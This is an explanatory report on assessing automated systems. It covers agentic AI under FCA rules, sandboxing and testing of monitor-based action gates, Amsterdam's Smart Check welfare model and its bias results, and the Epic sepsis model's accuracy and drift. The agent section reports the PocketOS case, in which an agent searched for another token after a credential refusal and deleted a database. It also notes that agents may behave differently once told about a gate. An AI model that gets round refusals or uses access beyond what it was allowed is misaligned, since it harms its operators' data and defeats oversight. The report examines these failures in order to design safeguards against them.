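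Business Quarter also notes that an app that only displays financial information may come under the FCA's rules when its developer adds functions. A budgeting assistant that gains a "move money" tool needs a new entry in its inventory, and its provider may need FCA authorisation.

The FCA's expectations are less specific than the six agencies' advice, at least as these summaries describe them, and give no numerical threshold for human approval. Its earlier observations on AI and cyber resilience describe human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on model permissions as useful safeguards, but Regulation Tomorrow (2026) stresses that the observations create no new requirements. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the regulator added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

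### Can anyone list what a general-purpose agent can do?

A refund agent has a handful of tools, but a coding agent with a command line can run any program on the machine and write new ones, so its possible actions are practically endless. Critics could object that requiring an assessment to list them all would rule out general-purpose agents, or reduce them to ordinary automation with a fixed set of actions. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, raises a related concern that human oversight can appear "fundamentally at odds" with agentic AI.

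One answer is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live data and no credentials of its own. The agent can try any command there, because the company can throw the whole environment away. The inventory then covers only the ways out of the sandbox, such as a code repository, three approved websites and a request for a temporary token, so it stays short no matter how many commands the agent can run.

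Another approach is to group actions by effect. Deleting, paying, sending, publishing and granting access cover most of the serious harm, whatever method the agent uses. The services that perform these actions can block them by default and require a person's approval when the agent needs to take one. An unfamiliar request then causes a delay, which is usually less harmful than an unexpected loss.

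Railway's 48-hour delay lets the host undo a deletion even if nobody predicted why an agent would request it. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

Even with these answers, a list of single actions can miss combinations, and the six agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences. An agent without access to production might edit a script that another system later runs with full privileges. The inventory should therefore record what uses each output next.

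The objection does hold for one kind of deployment, in which an agent has full administrator access and permission to do whatever seems useful. Nobody can credibly estimate an upper limit on the loss such an agent could cause. But that is a reason to deny it administrator access, and it would keep most of its usefulness for writing and testing code without that access.

### Testing a change against old logs

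Any change to permissions or approval rules can have side effects. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the risk of a change before it goes live, using logs the deployer already has.

In their main example, a second model (the monitor) gives each of the agent's proposed actions a risk score. A gate then uses the score to decide whether the action goes ahead. The deployer wants to know what would happen with a stricter gate. For each episode, meaning one recorded run of the agent, the method replays the new rule on the recorded scores until it first gives a different decision from the old one. There are three possible results:

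- **Agree.** The new gate would have allowed everything, so the recorded outcome still applies.
- **Stop.** The new gate would have ended the episode. Any harm before that point still counts, and the deployer decides in advance how to value the unfinished task.
- **Continue.** The new gate would have refused one action and let the agent try something else. The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

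The probability of harm after the change is the sum of three parts:

P(harm) = P(agree and harm) + P(stop and harm before it) + P(continue and harm)

In the paper's made-up example, an episode has four steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that stops any step scoring above 0.94 would end the episode at the third step. It would prevent harm that occurs at the fourth step but not harm that occurs at the second. A log that records only whether harm occurred, and not at which step, can't distinguish these cases, however many episodes it contains.

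If the gate refuses an action and lets the agent retry, the deployer can calculate only a range for the harm rate. Suppose the deployer has 1,000 logged episodes and will accept harm in at most 3% of them. The new gate would have made the same decisions as the old one in 940 episodes, nine of which ended in harm. In the other 60, it would have refused an action, and no harm had occurred by that point. If none of those 60 ended in harm after the refusal, the harm rate would be 0.9% (9 of 1,000). If all of them did, it would be 6.9% (69 of 1,000). The deployer therefore can't tell from the log whether the new gate would meet the 3% limit.

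The company can narrow the range by restoring a saved copy of the system at the moment of each refusal and letting the agent continue. If six of the 60 reruns end in harm, the estimate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably below 2.5%, and the company can approve the gate. Imperfect copies add uncertainty only to the rerun episodes, which are 6% of the total. If restoring a copy shifts the chance of harm in those episodes by at most five percentage points, the overall estimate moves by at most 0.3 points.

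Zhao and colleagues tested the method on command-line agents in a sandbox, in 16 runs totaling about 49,000 episodes. They could not decide from a log of 7,200 episodes alone whether to approve either of two retry gates. After rerunning only the episodes that each gate had blocked, they reached the same two decisions as live tests. Their predicted harm rates were within the margin of 1.5 percentage points they had set in advance. Not counting the log they already had, this took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to make those decisions.

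When the log didn't show at which step harm occurred, the highest harm rate that the researchers could not rule out for a stopping gate rose by up to 2.5 times. Deployers should therefore record the time of each harmful action and save the system's state at points where a future gate might intervene.

The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the new gate in advance. In the experiments, its predictions failed when the researchers told the agent about the gate, and also when they started reruns from a clean workspace even though the live agents shared one. A company that announces a new rule in the prompt therefore needs to run new tests.

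Logs are also of little help in finding rare disasters. If an agent deletes a database once in 100,000 episodes, a log of 7,200 episodes has about a 7% chance of containing at least one case. The company has to find that risk in its action inventory.

Both approaches apply when a company removes a permission, because the agent may keep working after it is refused. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential problem in staging and searched for another token. Before relying on a new restriction, the booking company could test it by restoring its sandbox to the point where the agent was refused and leaving a fake token in an unrelated file. If the agent tries to use the fake token, the company knows that real tokens on the same machine are at risk and can move them where the agent can't access them.

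## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

A wrongful flag on a welfare application looks like a correct one until someone investigates. This makes it harder to notice than the deletion of PocketOS's database by an agent, which the company's founder knew about within minutes. A wrongful flag harms the applicant, who never uses the system.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag potentially fraudulent welfare applications. The city had reason to be careful, because that year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers both cases and reports a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse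 Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of Smart Check from the city.

### How Smart Check selected applications

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

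According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the model used address and housing details from the population register and information on income, assets and earlier benefits from the welfare department. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each characteristic contributed to the total.

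Amsterdam aimed to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It later estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Three months of the projected savings would have covered both, so cost was never a major part of the case against the project.

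### The reviews and the Participation Council

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. By comparison, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, disagreed with the other reviewers. City staff presented the model to it in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, for reasons that openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises:

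- The model used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. The developers could address the council's first objection, which was about the design, but changing the variables could not resolve its second, which was about whether the city needed the model at all.

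Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, found a similar gap in the city's documents. The documents explained the choice of variables and model type, but not why the city needed machine learning or whether it had considered simpler rules.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

A false positive is an application that the model flags although it doesn't warrant an investigation. A false negative is one that warrants an investigation but isn't flagged. A group's false positive rate is the chance that the model flags a member whose application doesn't warrant an investigation. It equals the group's false positives divided by the number of its members whose applications don't warrant an investigation.

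Overall accuracy can hide large differences in this rate. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applications from each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| False negatives | 120 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 160 |
| Correctly left alone | 720 | 640 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **False positive rate** | **10%** | **20%** |

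In each group of 1,000 applications, 200 warrant an investigation and the model classifies 800 correctly. In group A, its mistakes are mostly failures to flag applications that warrant an investigation, while in group B they are mostly needless investigations. A blameless applicant in group B is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A.

Smart Check's first version had this problem. The first four rows below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the accuracy figures follow from them.

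| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

An assessment that reported only accuracy would have shown a difference of two percentage points, even though the false positive rates differed by 18 points. The fourth row shows the opposite disparity, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, and someone could use it to argue that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

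### Why a model cannot meet every fairness measure

The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates, the share of each group whose applications warranted an investigation. Calculated from the table, the base rates were about 47% for the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% for the others.

Three quantities determine the false positive rate: the base rate (p), the share of flags that are wrong (w) and the share of problem applications that the model finds (d).

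False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × d

If w and d are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrongful flags or finds nothing.

Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 10% are problem applications in the first group and 30% in the second. In both groups, the model finds 60% of the problem applications and has a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 15% of the first group's applications, 60 correctly and 90 wrongly, so 60% of those flags are wrong. It flags 25% of the second group's, 180 correctly and 70 wrongly, so 28% are wrong.

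The city could keep both false positive rates at 10% and have the same share of flags, half, be wrong in each group. But the model would then have to find 90 of the 100 problem applications in the first group and only 70 of the 300 in the second. Some pairs of measures can improve together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it says that less bias on one measure always means more on another. But an imperfect model can't equalise all of the measures when base rates differ.

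Someone therefore has to choose a measure and defend it. Amsterdam chose wrongful flags as a share of the whole group, the second row of its table, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The aim is reasonable, but the measure doesn't protect blameless applicants equally. With the base rates above, if the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rate would still be about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others.

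The base rates may be unreliable because they come from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that a dataset alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or a product of how officials collected and labelled the data. If investigators treat a language mistake as suspicious, people whose first language isn't Dutch will appear to have a higher base rate.

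### The correction and the pilot

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

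The team also measured the caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The model then learned a weaker link between non-Western applicants' characteristics and risk, and in tests on past data the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the city hadn't tested for differences by parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before the reweighting, and that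 the difference grew afterward.

The pilot began in spring or summer 2023 (the sources give different months) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. An employee checked whether each flagged application needed an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Other applications followed the normal route, though staff could still refer them to investigators.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, past data | Reweighted model, live pilot |
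|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch applicants |
| Sex | Women wrongly flagged more often | Men, by 14% | Little change for men | Women, by 22% |

The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. However, according to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

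The design of the pilot made this disagreement hard to settle. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with it. In a better pilot, caseworkers would have screened every application without seeing the model's score. Investigators would also have checked a random sample of the applications that neither flagged, because false negatives otherwise mostly go undetected.

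The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% higher rate. Even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The figures would be even less reliable for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

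### Why the correction may not have carried over

Chance may explain part of the reversal, but there are other reasons to expect a correction made on historical data to fail on new applicants.

The training data came only from people whom the city had already investigated, and more than half of those investigations had been warranted. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a high share of problem cases tends to flag too many ordinary ones. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this made the threshold of 0.56 too low, which it considers easy to fix. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

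Reweighting can also overcorrect, because the size of the correction depends on the gap in the old data. Suppose 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged in the old data, and reweighting removes this gap by shifting the difference by four percentage points. If the uncorrected model would have had a gap of only one point among new applicants, the same shift would make the rate of wrongful flags three points higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants.

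Drift is another possible cause. The test applications were more than a year old when the pilot began, and Weerts notes that a change in law or policy can make past decisions a poor guide to new ones.

The city could have detected the reversal at less risk to applicants by testing the reweighted model on several months of new applications without consequences for anyone. It had already tested the first model without such consequences. Instead, after a good result on past data, it started a pilot in which a flag could lead to a real investigation. Before the pilot, the city presented the results on past data as established advantages in its Algorithm Register entry, writing that the model could judge applications better than a staff member. The entry still included this claim in September 2025, two years after the city had stopped using the model.

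### What an assessment owes the people it affects

When an application is flagged, investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, acknowledged that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

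An assessment should estimate this harm in figures. For example, if a city receives 5,000 applications a year, wrongly flags 4% of them and takes three weeks to clear each one, 200 people will wait a combined 600 weeks for money they are entitled to. The final decision in all 200 cases could still be correct, so a review of decisions alone would find nothing wrong.

Amsterdam published a description of the model in a national register, which is more than many cities do, but the entry describes no step for telling applicants that the model had flagged them. The entry helps journalists and researchers, but someone applying for welfare is unlikely to look it up. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* found that few of the people under investigation realised that an automated system had scored them.

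Under Dutch administrative law, using an algorithm to select a case for investigation is not a formal decision, so many of the rules that protect people against decisions don't apply. Meuwese and colleagues explain that general principles, such as the duty to take care and give reasons, still matter, but it is unclear what they require here. An applicant who gets the benefit after a needless investigation has no refusal to appeal against.

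Flags are also difficult to explain, even though the city chose the model for its explainability. Staff can see how much someone's housing situation added to the score, but the reason it added that amount is a statistical pattern in old cases. Meuwese and colleagues doubt that a resident could use such an explanation to challenge a flag.

A city could still give flagged applicants a remedy by writing to them within a week, naming the characteristics that raised their score most and letting them correct wrong data. An employee who hasn't seen the score could then review the application again, and the city could pay an advance if the review took longer than a set time. The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment must address complaint procedures, but a procedure that covers only final decisions would miss most of the harm here.

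### Did the assessment work?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. This could be seen as the assessment working as intended, since the city measured errors by group, compared them with its caseworkers' errors, let outsiders run their own tests and abandoned the model after it had screened only about 1,600 applications. People who had worked on the model for years accepted the result, although some wanted 12 more months to improve it. At the pilot's pace, the extra year would have brought the total close to the number of applications needed to measure the bias properly.

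The alderman stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty, but no pilot of any size could do that. A condition that a model could either pass or fail would specify the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it, and would be set before anyone saw the results.

The other reading is that the project should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, told reporters that the city had used every tool for responsible AI and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In early November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because it hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.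 City council members first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work, when their main remaining choice was whether to interrupt it.

On its own, Amnesty's argument would also rule out selection by caseworkers, who were biased as well, and the city has to select applications somehow. The Participation Council's objection is stronger. In 2022 it asked whether such intrusive processing was justified for so few cases, and passing every bias test wouldn't have settled that. The assessment worked as a test of the model, but the city should have settled with the council whether it needed a model before training one.

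Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when Amsterdam stopped the model, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

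## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Checking a flag is harder in a hospital than it was in Amsterdam, where staff could investigate the application again. Doctors treat the patients a model flags, and the treatment can change the outcome that would have shown whether the flag was right.

The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several times an hour, it uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. The model can't order tests or drugs. It does harm mainly by missing patients who are becoming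 septic and by sending false alerts, which take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

### The 2021 validation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, which is a test on patients whose data the developer did not use. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%.

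The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. The team measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

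Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

### Why only 12% of the alerts were correct

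Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, here 83%. A nurse who receives an alert needs a third figure, the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how common sepsis is:

Share correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

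In 1,000 hospital stays at Michigan's sepsis rate, 66 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 (17%) of the 934 patients without sepsis. Only 22 of the 181 flagged patients (12%) have sepsis, so staff have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

Most alerts are false because so few patients have sepsis. Doubling the sensitivity to 66% would raise the share of correct alerts to only about 22%, while raising the specificity from 83% to 95% would bring it to 32%. If sepsis became half as common, the share would fall to 6% even with no change in the model.

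Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed even more than 67% of the septic patients. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain the 0.63.

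Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and were flagged by the model, but had not received antibiotics in time. This is a serious potential benefit for a single hospital system in less than a year, if staff would have acted on the alerts. The model generated alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each such patient (6,971 divided by 183).

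### How a model can copy the clinicians' suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders appear in the record that the model uses as input. If an antibiotic order raises the score, the model may seem to have predicted sepsis when the score only reflects the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

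Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for it in 77,582 stays at the same hospital system. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
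| Also before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when tested only on the scores that could have given clinicians new information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed an order for suspected sepsis before the patient met the criteria.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline, because a patient's record also contains less information early in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so leakage may account for less than half of the drop in Epic's AUC. A hospital deciding whether to use the alerts still has to judge them by the last row of the table.

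Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence of better patient outcomes. One such study compared periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, so the apparent improvement could partly come from staff recording more of the mild cases once they were looking for sepsis.

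### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

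In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUC of 0.90 for the new version in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the old one. Three more evaluations followed in 2026. The figures below use versions of the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis and count each stay once.

| Setting | Stays or visits | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems, locally trained, alerts on | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
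| Mass General Brigham, locally trained, alerts hidden | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, not locally trained, alerts hidden | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version outperformed the original at all four systems in the first row, and its AUC there was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no significant decline at Mass General Brigham when scores that followed orders for antibiotics or blood cultures were removed. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when scores that followed the first lactate order were removed. Leakage is probably a much smaller problem than before, but hospitals should still test for it.

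None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts save lives. Their results also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital comparing its result with Epic's therefore needs to check that both used the same definition.

### Why each hospital has to test the model itself

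The four-system study shows why a hospital can't copy another's settings without local validation, which is a test on its own patients. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more septic patients while the software appeared to work normally.

The new version is unreliable in the first hour of care unless the patient has had a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without having had one, so the study's researchers excluded them. If they count as missed, the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

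Epic's other prediction tools also need local testing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that their accuracy in real hospitals was lower than Epic had reported and varied widely.

Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, calculating scores without showing them to staff. The hospital then compares the scores with patients' outcomes, using only scores calculated before clinicians' first orders. It needs around 92 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points. At the four-system study's average sepsis rate of 3.3%, that would take about 2,800 visits, which is feasible for many smaller hospitals too.

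### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alerts start to dismiss alerts without looking, and may then dismiss a correct one. This is called alert fatigue. Sensitivity doesn't measure it, because a correct alert counts as a detected case even if staff dismiss it.

Counting each stay once also understates the alert burden, because one patient can trigger many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted six false alerts for every correct one when they analysed the Tufts data by stay. When they checked every hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, the ratio rose to 24 to one and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Mass General Brigham's locally trained version reached an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training may explain part of the difference,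 although the two teams calculated their figures differently.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share of correct alerts stayed low. At Tufts, a similar mute cut the hourly AUC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. The researchers think that early false alerts triggered mutes that blocked later, correct alerts for the same patients. A hospital should test the muting rule together with the model and count how many septic patients had their only timely alert muted.

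### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. This was three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the increase at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week starting three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it:

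| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't account for the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been only 14%. The hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores.

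This is drift in the inputs, because more patients had readings that raise the score. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also drift. Before the pandemic, fever and rapid breathing might have pointed to a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 they often came from a virus, which antibiotics don't treat. A score of 8 could therefore mean a different chance of bacterial sepsis in April than in January. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

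### A statistic for inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from a baseline. To calculate it:

1. Divide the patients into groups, for example by breathing rate or by score.
2. Record each group's share of patients in a normal period (b) and in the current period (c).
3. For each group, calculate (c − b) × ln(c/b), where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. Add up the results.

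By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a large one. The COVID-19 figures provide an example. If the model's formula stays the same, a shift in its scores has to come from its inputs, so the patients can form two groups, those with and without an alert. The share with an alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%:

PSI = (0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) ≈ 0.10

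The share of patients with alerts had more than doubled, but the index had barely reached the lower limit. A week earlier, the index was 0.03. With two groups, the index can't reflect changes within each group, so a hospital should use more groups and track important inputs separately.

The hospital's own history is also a better baseline than the usual limits. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. In the second week of the pandemic it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above the earlier average. If Michigan followed the same pattern as the group, a simple chart of this share would have given staff reason to investigate one or two weeks before nurses' complaints led Michigan to stop the alerts.

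The PSI doesn't need ground truth, so a hospital can calculate it every day. For the same reason, it can't show whether the alerts are correct. If the same readings come to indicate a different risk of sepsis, the index stays at zero.

### A control chart for outcomes

To detect a decline in accuracy, a hospital has to track outcomes. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to be chance. Suppose clinicians review 100 randomly chosen alerts from each week, and normally 20 are correct. To detect a fall to 10, the hospital sets a reference value halfway between 10 and 20, at 15. Each week it subtracts the number of correct alerts from 15 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the total exceeds 10, the hospital investigates.

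| Week | Correct alerts | 15 minus correct alerts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The cumulative chart raises the alarm in week 5, the third week of the decline. A chart that tested each week separately against a limit of three standard deviations would not yet have detected the decline, because it would have needed a count below 8. If the true rate stayed at 20%, the cumulative chart would give a false alarm less than once in ten years on average.

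This chart misses septic patients who never triggered an alert. The hospital can look for them by reviewing a sample of unflagged stays. In the 2021 validation, about 5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a sample of 100 would contain around five cases. The chart can also raise an alarm when sepsis becomes rarer, even if the model ranks patients as well as before, so the hospital should check the prevalence before concluding that the model has got worse.

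### Ground truth that comes late, or changes

A patient may develop sepsis days after an alert, so reviewers can't call the alert false until the patient has gone home. In the four-system study, septic patients typically stayed for 6 to 11 days. The detection delay for the chart above is therefore at least three weeks plus the wait for outcomes and the time to review them.

The official time of onset can also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model's warning could come five hours before the official onset and count as a success, but still be two hours later than when these clinicians would have started treatment.

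A more basic problem is that alerts change what happens to patients. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent ten of those cases. Only ten of the 100 alerts then count as correct in the records, so the model looks half as accurate as it is. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated this effect in simulations, where models appeared to perform worse when their alerts prevented more harm. A hospital that relied on these figures might turn off a model that was protecting patients.

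Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition counts patients only if they received both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order these for a patient with another illness, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted. A septic patient whom both the model and the doctors missed, and who was never treated, doesn't count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched versions.

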